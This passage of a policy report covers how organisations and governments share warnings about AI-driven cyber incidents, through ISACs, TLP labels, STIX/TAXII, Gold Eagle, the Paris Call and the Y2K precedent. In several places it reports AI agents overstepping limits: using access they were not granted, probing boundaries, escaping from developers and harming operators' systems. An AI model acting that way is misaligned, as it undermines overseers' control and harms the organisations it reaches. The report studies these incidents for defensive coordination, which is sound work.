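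Organisations also write down the circumstances of an incident. CISA has published a checklist for incidents that involve AI, which covers what happened, how the victim detected it, and which AI systems and users it affected (Smith, 2025, *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*).

Next, the company and the ISAC check the evidence. The address may belong to a cloud company that rents it to a new customer every few hours, so blocking it could cut members off from an innocent supplier. The ISAC's analysts compare the address with other members' reports and run the script on an isolated machine to see what it does.

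The logs also contain the contractor's name and perhaps some customers' details. The company removes whatever a recipient does not need. To get the legal protection of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, American companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The ISAC will often leave out the victim's name as well, since few companies want their competitors to know about a break-in.

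The sender then gives the warning a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains this convention.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
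| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

A security firm may pass a warning marked AMBER to the clients it protects, but not one marked AMBER+STRICT. No technical control enforces these labels, but a member that ignores them risks losing the other members' trust and perhaps its membership.

Software needs warnings in a fixed format. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for threat information. In STIX, the suspicious address becomes an indicator record with a pattern to search for, a date from which it is valid and, optionally, an expiry date and a level of confidence. Other records link it to the script and to the technique the intruder used, and each record can carry its TLP label. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a standard way to deliver these records. The ISAC puts them on a server,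 and each member's software connects at intervals and downloads everything added since its last connection. If the software connects once a day, the warning may be a day old when it arrives.

The recipient's software searches its old logs for the pattern, in case the intruder has already been there, and adds the pattern to its live alarms. The script's fingerprint matches only exact copies, so it won't catch an attacker who has an AI model write a new script for each victim. The two-second rhythm may stay useful for longer, but it is harder to write as a pattern and more likely to match a harmless backup program.

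Finally, recipients report back. STIX has a "sighting" record for this, which gives the time and number of matches. A sighting at a second company suggests a campaign. If ten members complain of false alarms, the ISAC can withdraw the indicator before members start ignoring its warnings.

New ISACs are still forming. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* reports that eight American telecoms companies set one up in 2026 to cover blind spots in their individual defences, partly because attackers were using AI. The companies' security chiefs sit on its board.

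### What else can be shared, and what it gives away

Members can share more than indicators, but almost anything that helps a defender also helps an attacker who gets hold of it.

| Item | Value to another defender | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Something to search for at once | Shows which addresses and files to abandon |
| Detector code | A working tool that others can inspect and improve | Lets the attacker rehearse until nothing triggers it |
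| Test data | A way to compare detectors on the same cases | Shows which cases the testers did not think of |
| Trained detection models | Good detection without the cost of training | Allows unlimited practice, and may leak private training data |
| Vulnerability reports | Time to fix or shield the weak point | A way in, until everyone has installed the fix |

Leaks of some items stay dangerous longer than leaks of others. An attacker can replace an exposed address within minutes, so when an indicator leaks, defenders lose little beyond that one clue. A leaked vulnerability report stays dangerous until every user has installed the fix, which can take years for industrial controllers. It makes sense to share indicators widely and quickly, and to restrict trained models and unpatched flaws to a few recipients. Members that cannot share a detector can still let others submit items for it to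 check, and limit how many each may submit.

Incidents caused by AI agents often leave little information to put in an indicator. In the Infosecurity Magazine article *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when a model uses access it should not have had, there is no patch to issue and no signature to match. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations, convened by the chip maker Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for such cases. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would turn them into tests, detection rules and recommended settings that anyone could use. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. SAFE's backers announced it as a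 draft and asked for proposals on how it should work.

### Gold Eagle and the AI-ISAC

Vulnerability reports have long had their own process, in which a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and does not publish it until there is a fix. If the flaw affects many makers, a coordinator brings them together. In the United States this is often the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which uses a platform called VINCE. AI models now find flaws faster than many maintainers, some of them unpaid volunteers, can deal with the reports.

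The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, on 14 July 2026 under an executive order signed six weeks earlier, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it, and companies take part voluntarily. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes the participants as AI developers, including developers of open-source models, and providers of essential services. Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* reports that the White House would not tell reporters which companies had joined.

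The government has published little about the procedure, but ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* and officials' remarks make its outline clear. Software with an AI front end takes in and sorts the reports. Because AI models also report flaws that do not exist, it then has to validate each report, usually by reproducing the flaw on a test copy. It also removes duplicates, since researchers using the same model may well find the same bug. Each report that passes these checks opens a case in VINCE, where CERT/CC can contact the maker of the flawed software.

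People look at the highest-ranked cases first, but the agencies have not published a formula for the ranking. Jay Gazlay, who manages vulnerabilities at CISA, indicated some of the criteria in a speech on 28 October, which MeriTalk covered in *CISA Official*. He said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". He wants proof that someone can exploit a flaw, and he prioritises flaws that are in internet-facing systems or that attackers already use.

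Specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) expected the clearinghouse to achieve little by coordinating searches, because researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. They thought it would be more useful for telling infrastructure operators which fixes matter and how to shield equipment that they cannot patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that CERT/CC has too few funded analysts for a programme of this size, and that a single store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for hackers. Alex Stamos of the AI security firm Corridor sees no need for the government to step in. His firm works in the same field, but similar projects launched within a few months by IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard lend his view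 some support.

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already taking in and ranking flaws. More than three months later, Gazlay said that it was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, and MeriTalk's account of his speech gives no number of flaws fixed. Moussouris had asked in August for a baseline against which to measure results. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how well Gold Eagle is working. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that the programme's political sponsor, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had presented it, lost his post in November.

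The same article states as fact the doubtful claim that the rush to patch AI-discovered flaws caused the autumn's outages at banks, airlines and technology companies. According to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026), officials have explicitly tied only one outage to AI, that of an internal communications system at the NSA. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The transport secretary told the Senate on 2 December that a badly configured router had grounded the country's flights, as MeriTalk reports in *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. Still, even the one confirmed case is a reason to rank flaws carefully, so that operators can postpone the patches that can safely wait and make fewer changes in haste.

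The AI-ISAC is further behind. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed it as a centre for sharing warnings about AI threats. CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* describes the plans that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, set out in early 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline. The centre does not appear to have launched by early December. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, questions the need for it because the government can already send AI warnings through existing ISACs. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping that role, but it is right that the warnings don't require a new centre. A new centre would be more useful for bringing AI developers together with the operators their agents might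 harm, because a power company's ISAC has no particular reason to include an AI laboratory.

### What pooling gains, and what delay costs

The case for sharing rests on simple arithmetic. If each of n members has a probability p of noticing an attack, and they notice independently of one another, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A member that notices 5 per cent of attacks misses most of them. But if 50 such members monitor independently, the probability that at least one notices a given attack is 92 per cent.

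Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose the 50 members use only five detection products between them, and all users of a product notice or miss an attack together. The group then has only five independent chances to notice the attack, and the probability of detection falls to 23 per cent. An ISAC whose members all buy from the same vendor gains much less from pooling than its size suggests. False alarms also add up across members, which is one reason for the ISAC to check warnings before sending them on.

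Noticing an attack helps the other members only if the warning reaches them before the attacker does. Suppose an attacker targets the 50 members one per day, and every member warned in time can protect itself. On average, the attacker will have reached 18 or 19 members by the time one notices or none are left to attack. The table shows how many of the remaining members a warning would save.

| Delay between noticing and warning | Members saved, on average |
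|---|---|
| None | 32 |
| 10 days | 23 |
| 30 days | 7 |
| 70 days | 0 |

An attack that hits every organisation at once leaves no time to pass on warnings or detection tools. The French refrigeration attack was over in one night, so no warning from the first shop could have helped the others. The supermarkets attacked elsewhere in Europe in November had more than two weeks' notice and could tell from the news alone which equipment to check.

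The 70 days in the table is a median from real incidents. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents did harm that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger listed 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from an agent's first harmful action to public disclosure. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach, which is not far from that median.

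The median delay includes the time before the developer noticed anything, so both better detection and faster sharing would shorten it. A developer may also warn the victim privately before telling the public, and the private warning is the one that matters for defence. However, the ledger cannot include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, and those will have the longest delays. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. TAXII can deliver a warning within minutes of its release, so quicker formats would do almost nothing to shorten a delay of ten weeks.

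There is little research on whether sharing improves defence, despite the enthusiasm for it, and the best studies predate today's AI agents. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, compared the indicators sold by two leading commercial vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged between 2.5 and 4 per cent. When both vendors had the same indicator, one vendor's customers received it about a month after the other's. The low overlap suggests that each observer sees a small and different part of what attackers do, which is a reason to pool indicators, but a month's delay would remove much of the benefit.

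*Helping Hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed a volunteer coalition of more than 4,000 members that shared warnings about online threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. Other abuse lists already included 58 per cent of the website addresses on the coalition's blocklist when it added them, but only about a quarter of the small share that concerned the pandemic. Members who shared an unusual problem could therefore give each other new information, and the same may be true of operators facing rogue agents. The study measured the warnings but not break-ins, so it does not show whether the recipients were any safer.

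### Why organisations keep warnings to themselves

A company that shares a warning may supply evidence against itself, which customers could use if they sue over the breach. The 2015 Act protects companies that share indicators under its rules. It also covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping law, and a senior official told The Record that the Act makes Gold Eagle possible. But since September 2025 it has been kept in force only by short extensions, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026. Companies' lawyers will find it hard to approve permanent sharing arrangements under a law that may lapse within weeks. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations want Congress to keep a clause in the annual defence bill that would renew the Act until 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible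 Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes another proposal, a bill for a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, to learn from them rather than assign blame. The board would have no power to punish, and nobody would face liability on the basis of its findings.

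Competition law worries companies because an ISAC brings competitors together. The 2015 Act exempts the exchange of indicators from American antitrust law, but a frank discussion of strategy or of a shared supplier's failings goes beyond exchanging indicators. A federal council called CIPAC protected such discussions until the Trump administration ended it. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which dates from mid-2026 and consists of four types of council for government and industry. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that ANCHOR-CI's charter omits the old protections. Health-ISAC's security chief wants the government to close that gap. This looks like the easiest obstacle to remove, since companies have had and used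 this protection before.

Secrecy is harder to overcome, because developers often want to withhold the details that would help others most. Manifold found that only 12 per cent of the incident disclosures gave the exact model and version, and 24 per cent fully explained the root cause. TLP labels and SAFE's confidential reports would let a developer tell a limited circle more than it tells the public, but the developer would still decide what to share. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, proposed that American officials regularly interview employees of leading AI companies, run a hotline with staff trained to recognise AI emergencies, and place inspectors inside the companies. An inspector could learn of an incident without waiting for the company to report it, but would need clear authority to warn outsiders.

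Even a company with no legal worries and nothing to hide may not bother to share warnings. It pays its own analysts to prepare them, while the benefit goes almost entirely to other members. If everyone reasons this way, many members of the ISAC will read warnings but few will contribute them. An ISAC can give full access only to members that contribute, but small members that rarely detect anything would then lose the warnings they most need.

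Governments can also make reporting compulsory. Under a rule that CISA proposed in 2024, about 316,000 American organisations would have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The final version went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule would not shorten the time it takes to notice an incident, because the 72 hours would not start until the organisation was aware of it.

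The reports would go to CISA, which would have to turn them into warnings for everyone else. According to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026), the division that deals with outside partners had lost 96 of its 189 staff since January 2025. Democrats, who take control of the House in January, say they will try to reverse such cuts and speed up the hiring of cyber security staff.

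## Coalitions of governments, firms and universities

Even a fully staffed national agency can learn very late that an AI agent has escaped from a company abroad, as Australia did with the Medicare breach. During 2026, governments and companies set up several international arrangements to speed up warnings about such escapes, and some older arrangements were extended to cover AI.

### The Paris Call and other arrangements

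On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people from governments, AI companies and research, some by video. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promise to agree on a common way of testing advanced models and to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository. Developers promise to build ways to stop their models, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also promise early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents", according to the text quoted by Global News.

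Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the first signatories. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, as did the heads of Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil-society signatories were LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Britain took part in the meeting but is not on the list. Global News counts Japan among the endorsers, but ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan did not join the declaration. Japan's chief cabinet secretary said the next day that it was too early to settle on a particular approach.

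BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. It does not set up a new body to pass on warnings; the signatories agreed only to study creating one. Libnanews (2026) adds that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, report that Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an AI incident line between the two countries.

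The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, exchange information about threats. In June 2026, the heads of these agencies warned in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026) that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. They told organisations to take systems offline where possible, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment and rehearse their response to a breach. Satter (2026), in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, found that the statement gave little detail and mostly repeated standard advice. The French refrigeration attack four months later suggests that this advice was worth repeating.

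The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reports that eleven governments agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul that their new AI safety institutes would share information and research. The resulting network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an agreement between two members to exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations. The institutes are therefore well placed to compare detection tools, but they are mainly research bodies and do not run an emergency service.

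Nvidia convened the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has proposed SAFE, an exchange for incidents and near misses. In August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking for a collective response to AI-powered attacks. According to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026), the signatories want governments to share intelligence and help with funding, and AI developers to offer money, hands-on support and access to their models. They did not specify any amounts of money.

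| Arrangement | Members | What they share | Legal force | Joint backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | 6 states, 10 companies, 4 civil-society bodies at signing | Early warnings, non-sensitive test results | Voluntary | None |
| US–China incident line | Two governments | Notice of AI incidents, once it works | No formal agreement | None |
| Five Eyes cyber agencies | Agencies of five countries | Threat information, joint advice | Advice only, for the organisations that receive it | None; each organisation prepares its own recovery |
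| Network of AI institutes | Government institutes, from eleven founding governments | Research, test methods, evaluations | Voluntary | None |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 technology organisations | Tests and detection rules drawn from incidents, if SAFE goes ahead | Voluntary, still a draft | None |
| August open letter | More than 100 organisations | Nothing directly; it is an appeal | None | None |

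### Why nobody shares the backups

None of these coalitions has announced a shared backup system. The closest commitment is in the partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the two governments will exchange sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels and share lessons on domestic resilience. Neither country has offered to keep the other's services running.

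The gap matters most for the Paris Call, in which developers promise to be able to stop their models. BetaKit describes this as a commitment to shut systems down when things go wrong. If a developer stopped a model, a hospital or bank that depends on it would need a fallback at short notice, and the declaration leaves the hospital or bank entirely responsible for arranging one.

One reason for the gap is that a warning can easily be copied to a thousand recipients, while a spare pump can be in only one place. Operators also own their backups and adapt them to their machinery. Government programmes such as CI Fortify therefore ask each operator to prepare to isolate its own systems.

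Coalition members can share physical backups, though. American electricity companies have long lent each other repair crews after storms. Suppose ten water companies each have a 5 per cent chance of needing a spare set of controllers in a given year, and that one company's need doesn't affect the chance of another's. Two shared sets would be enough in about 99 years out of 100, so the group could buy two sets instead of ten. But if one attack disabled the controllers at all ten companies in one night, eight companies would have no spares. A shared stock is therefore much better suited to storms and ordinary breakdowns than to a fault or an intruder that reaches every company at once.

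Coalitions could more easily share the parts of a backup system that can be copied, such as designs, training for manual operation and honest drill results. They could also agree on how countries report which of their services are running, so that neighbours know where to send help. Oddly, none of the coalitions has done this, though it would cost very little compared with a stockpile.

### Members, duties and hubs

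A coalition that admits more members sees more attacks but is also more likely to leak. The formula for pooled detection applies to leaks as well. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking an item, the chance that it gets out is about 10 per cent with 10 members and about 70 per cent with 120. An alliance the size of Nvidia's can circulate detection rules and indicators but should not circulate details of unpatched flaws. A sensible coalition would share ordinary warnings with a large group and everything else with a small, vetted one, which is roughly how TLP labels already work.

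Duties to share information can be voluntary or binding. Binding duties are most useful when whoever holds the information would rather keep it quiet, as a developer might after its own AI agent has broken into someone else's systems. They matter less for warnings about a common enemy, because the sender loses little by giving them. Binding duties also require an authority that can inspect and punish, which usually doesn't exist between states.

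Finally, warnings can pass through a central hub or directly between members. If fifty members all keep in direct contact, they need 1,225 links (50 × 49 / 2), each with working contact details and some trust. With a hub they need only 50. The hub's staff can also remove duplicates and notice when three members have reported the same thing. But if intruders take the hub offline or send false warnings from it, this affects every member at once, which is another common-cause failure. The hub therefore needs a fallback. A printed list of telephone numbers for the ten or so most important members would be enough for the first day.

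### What universities can add

No university is on A Haber's list of signatories, although individual researchers such as Yoshua Bengio attended the Paris meeting. The absence of universities is a pity, because they can do some jobs that companies and governments do badly.

The most obvious reason to include universities is independent testing. A company that sells a detector has an incentive to report its best result, and a government may not want to embarrass a supplier it depends on. A team led from Delft University of Technology produced both studies in the previous section that measured what shared warnings contain. It found that two expensive commercial feeds barely overlapped, a result the vendors were unlikely to publish themselves.

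Open datasets matter because very low false positive rates are hard to prove. If a tool raises no false alarms in n harmless sessions, its true false positive rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. The company in the earlier example needed a rate of one in 100,000, which takes roughly 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to demonstrate. Few buyers have that many labelled records, but a university could collect them from several companies, remove the personal details and let every vendor test on the same set. The university would have to keep part of the set private, since attackers can download open data too.

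Universities can also host shared projects for organisations that do not trust one another. Carnegie Mellon already does this through CERT/CC, which handles reports of software flaws. CERT/CC is not fully neutral, because the institute that runs it depends on American defence funding. Competing software companies may accept that, but a Chinese ministry probably would not.

Academics are badly suited to other parts of the work. They want to publish, they are rarely available at night, and their research on advanced AI often depends on access that the companies can withdraw. A university would be a poor first point of contact for a live incident.

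### Who gets the best tools

Warnings help little if the recipient cannot act on them, and in 2026 access to the strongest defensive tools became very uneven. Anthropic claims that its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected defenders access to the model so they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar one.

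*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign affairs institute Chatham House, describes who had access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Glasswing included 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. The American government also had access to Anthropic's model, as did Britain's AI Security Institute, which published an evaluation. Anthropic had offered access to the European Union after talks and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board. OpenAI released its model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a limited group and decided to give the European Commission access. Most other governments, central banks and organisations had access to neither model.

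The excluded countries still get some protection. When a Glasswing partner finds and fixes a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in Kenya. But nobody has used the model to check the software that a Kenyan utility wrote for itself, and Kenyan officials cannot see first-hand what such models can do. Chatham House worries that most of the world will come to depend on American companies for its cyber security.

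Even close American allies found that they could lose access to AI models. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models, and Satter reports that the company had to disable a version of Mythos. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called this a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron used that month's G7 summit to seek a way round the block by having companies deploy advanced models through "trusted partners". Two weeks later, India and Japan asked for trusted access mechanisms, according to NewsX's *India, Japan deepen AI cooperation across full tech stack*. Until 11 October, a separate American block stopped laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access for testing.

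Dependence on foreign AI models is a practical problem for detection as well as a diplomatic one. A power company that uses a foreign model for monitoring could lose access because of another government's decision, even without an intrusion. Its detection needs a fallback too, perhaps a simple list of permitted connections and some canaries.

Chatham House describes two options for these "middle powers". They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access, though their patron may still withhold its best models in a crisis. Or they can coordinate with each other. Chatham House prefers coordination and wants the institutes' network strengthened to share threat information and support cross-border rapid response teams. It also suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for emergency talks. Its case for coordination is good,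 but it concedes that the next model with such skills is unlikely to come from outside the United States or China. Coordination can therefore improve the middle powers' bargaining position and their response to incidents, but they would still need access to American or Chinese models.

### What rivals can safely share

The "trusted partners" idea depends on excluding some countries. Sources told The National that it would help keep China from catching up with American and European technology (*G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). But an agent that escapes from an American laboratory may well attack a Chinese server, and both governments would then want to talk to each other.

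American officials could safely tell Beijing that an AI agent is loose, which addresses it is using and when they expect to stop it. Chinese network operators will soon see the addresses in their own logs, so the warning would do the United States almost no harm. The officials would withhold the model and anything that reveals how American intelligence watches Chinese networks.

Sharing is hardest when an AI agent breaks in through an unpatched flaw that also exists in American power stations. Describing the flaw would help China stop the agent but also give its military hackers a way into those power stations. American officials could send a rule that blocks the attack without explaining it, but a skilled reader can often work out the flaw from the rule. I expect either government would wait until its own operators had the fix, which might take weeks.

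Rivals also have to believe each other. A government that had ordered an attack could blame a runaway agent, and one that had lost control of an agent might not be believed. The claim of lost control is more credible if the government making it shuts the model down and hands over logs that match the records on the victim's servers. Kelly and colleagues argue in the title of their article that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first crisis, and a channel that officials already use for routine matters is more likely to work in an emergency. The two sides still have work to do. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) gives the Chinese name for their talks as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the Americans call them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

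An encouraging example comes from the end of 1999, when American and Russian officers feared that computer faults at the turn of the year might produce a false missile warning. For several weeks they sat together at an air force base in Colorado, with direct lines to Moscow, and watched American early-warning data. The Russians saw the warnings they needed without learning how the American sensors worked.

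### The precedent of the year 2000

That arrangement was a small part of the preparations for the Y2K problem, which are the closest precedent for an international effort that combined warnings with fallbacks. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Nobody knew how many power stations, banks or telephone exchanges would fail, and a failure in one country could affect others.

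In December 1998, officials in charge of Y2K work in more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in New York. They asked for a permanent office to connect them, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington early in 1999 with World Bank funding. Bruce McConnell, a former White House budget official, ran it with a small staff and no power to give orders to governments.

The centre worked mainly through national coordinators. Each country named one official who knew the state of its main services and could take calls from the others. The centre arranged regional meetings where neighbours could compare their preparations for electricity, telecommunications and transport, and it encouraged countries that had started late to borrow methods from those ahead. Continuity and emergency response was one of its six areas of work, but countries and companies prepared and paid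 for their own contingency plans, and the centre had no spare equipment to hand out.

On the night itself, midnight reached New Zealand 18 hours before New York, so American engineers could see whether similar equipment had already failed in New Zealand and still have most of a day to react. National coordinators posted the condition of their main services on a shared website. Governments could also use these reports to check rumours, such as a claim that a neighbour's power was out.

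Very little failed, and most of the faults were minor. An American ground station could not process data from intelligence satellites for some hours, and staff used a backup procedure. A more troubling error occurred at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, where a program miscalculated pregnant women's ages and so gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The error went unnoticed for months because the computer kept running and its answers looked normal.

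People have argued ever since about whether the effort was needed. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of this was wasted and that, for most systems, waiting and repairing what broke would have been cheaper. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had no more trouble. Many American schools and small businesses did nothing and were also fine.

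Defenders reply that engineers found and fixed real faults during testing, which is partly why the night passed quietly. Countries that spent little often relied less on computers, and they received software that suppliers had already fixed for richer customers. Companies in New York also credited their Y2K backup plans with helping them keep operating after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Both sides have a point, and no experiment can settle the dispute. The experience of the low spenders is good evidence that many organisations fixed things that could have waited. It is weaker evidence about power grids and banks, where waiting for a failure is a poor plan, and almost no evidence against the centre, which cost a tiny fraction of the total. For a later government choosing which part of the Y2K effort to copy, the list of national coordinators would be the best value.

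The Y2K centre would be harder to copy for AI. The Y2K problem had a known date, nobody was trying to make it worse, and the faulty code behaved the same way whether or not engineers were inspecting it. The centre could also finish its work and close in March 2000. An AI warning centre would have to keep monitoring for years, quite possibly through long periods with nothing to report, which governments find much harder to pay for.

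### Can voluntary promises work?

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call. But he said it would fail, as earlier voluntary standards have, without "teeth", meaning regulators who follow up. About 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, had made a similar argument in October. According to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they do not think voluntary commitments are enough and want an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents.

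The record so far supports them. Developers were already free to disclose incidents quickly and fully, but Manifold's ledger shows that they mostly did neither.

One argument for voluntary statements is that they are more politically feasible than a binding treaty. In September, 20 countries asked the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Laurence notes in *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?* that their statement also called for more sharing of information after serious incidents, and that the United States, China and France did not sign it. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that Trump told the General Assembly the same day that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A binding treaty that includes the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, is therefore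 very unlikely for now. Three of the largest American AI companies were able to sign the Paris Call without their government's consent.

Voluntary arrangements can also start sooner than mandatory ones. Congress passed the law behind CISA's incident reporting rule in 2022, but the final rule was still under review in October 2026. In the meantime, companies can agree on forms, contacts and definitions, which a later law could adopt. Because the promises are public, a journalist or shareholder can also compare what OpenAI signed in November with what it does after its next incident.

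Some signatories also have binding rules at home. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the bloc's technology chief, considers the act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Unlike the Paris Call, the act can be enforced in Europe, but it does little for a victim in Canada or Bahrain.

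The international Y2K centre was voluntary, but national laws supported it. In 1998 Congress made it less risky for companies to share information by limiting their liability for honest statements about their readiness and relaxing antitrust law so that competitors could compare notes. American securities regulators also required listed companies to disclose material Y2K problems, which made staying silent riskier. The signatories of the Paris Call could pass similar laws without waiting for the United States or China. A fall in the median delay of 70 days that Manifold recorded would be the first good evidence that their promises were working.

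## Continuity planning as practised, and where AI strains it

Even when governments and companies share warnings well, each hospital, bank or water company has to arrange its own fallback. Most already have a continuity plan, usually written for fires, floods, power cuts and ordinary cyberattacks. The method for writing these plans is well established and can handle much of the risk AI adds, but the assumptions planners make when they apply it are weak points.

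### The planning cycle

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) sets out a cycle of seven steps for an agency: adopt a policy, work out what an outage would do, take preventive measures, choose recovery strategies, write the plan, test it and keep it up to date. The *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024) from FEMA, the American disaster agency, has four steps that suit almost any organisation: identify the essential functions, find out what each one needs, assess the risks and choose the fallbacks.

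A function is essential if it has to continue during a disruption. Some functions are essential only in certain seasons, such as clearing snow from roads in winter.

Planners then carry out a business impact analysis, in which they estimate how the harm from losing each function grows over time. They set three measures:

- The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest interruption of the function that the organisation will accept.
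- The recovery time objective (RTO) is how soon the system behind the function must be working again.
- The recovery point objective (RPO) is how much recent data the organisation can afford to lose. If it backs up at midnight and the system fails at nine in the morning, nine hours of data are gone.

The RTO has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because staff need time to work through what piled up during the outage. Faster recovery is more expensive. For example, a duplicate system that takes over immediately costs far more than backup tapes. NIST recommends drawing one curve for the cost of downtime and another for the cost of recovery, and choosing the point where they cross. However, the combined cost may be lowest at a different point.

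NIST considers manual work an acceptable fallback mostly for short disruptions. For long ones, it expects the organisation to move to another site. A "hot" site has working equipment and staff, while a "cold" one has little more than space, power and telephone lines. American federal agencies must be able to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and keep them going at another site for up to 30 days.

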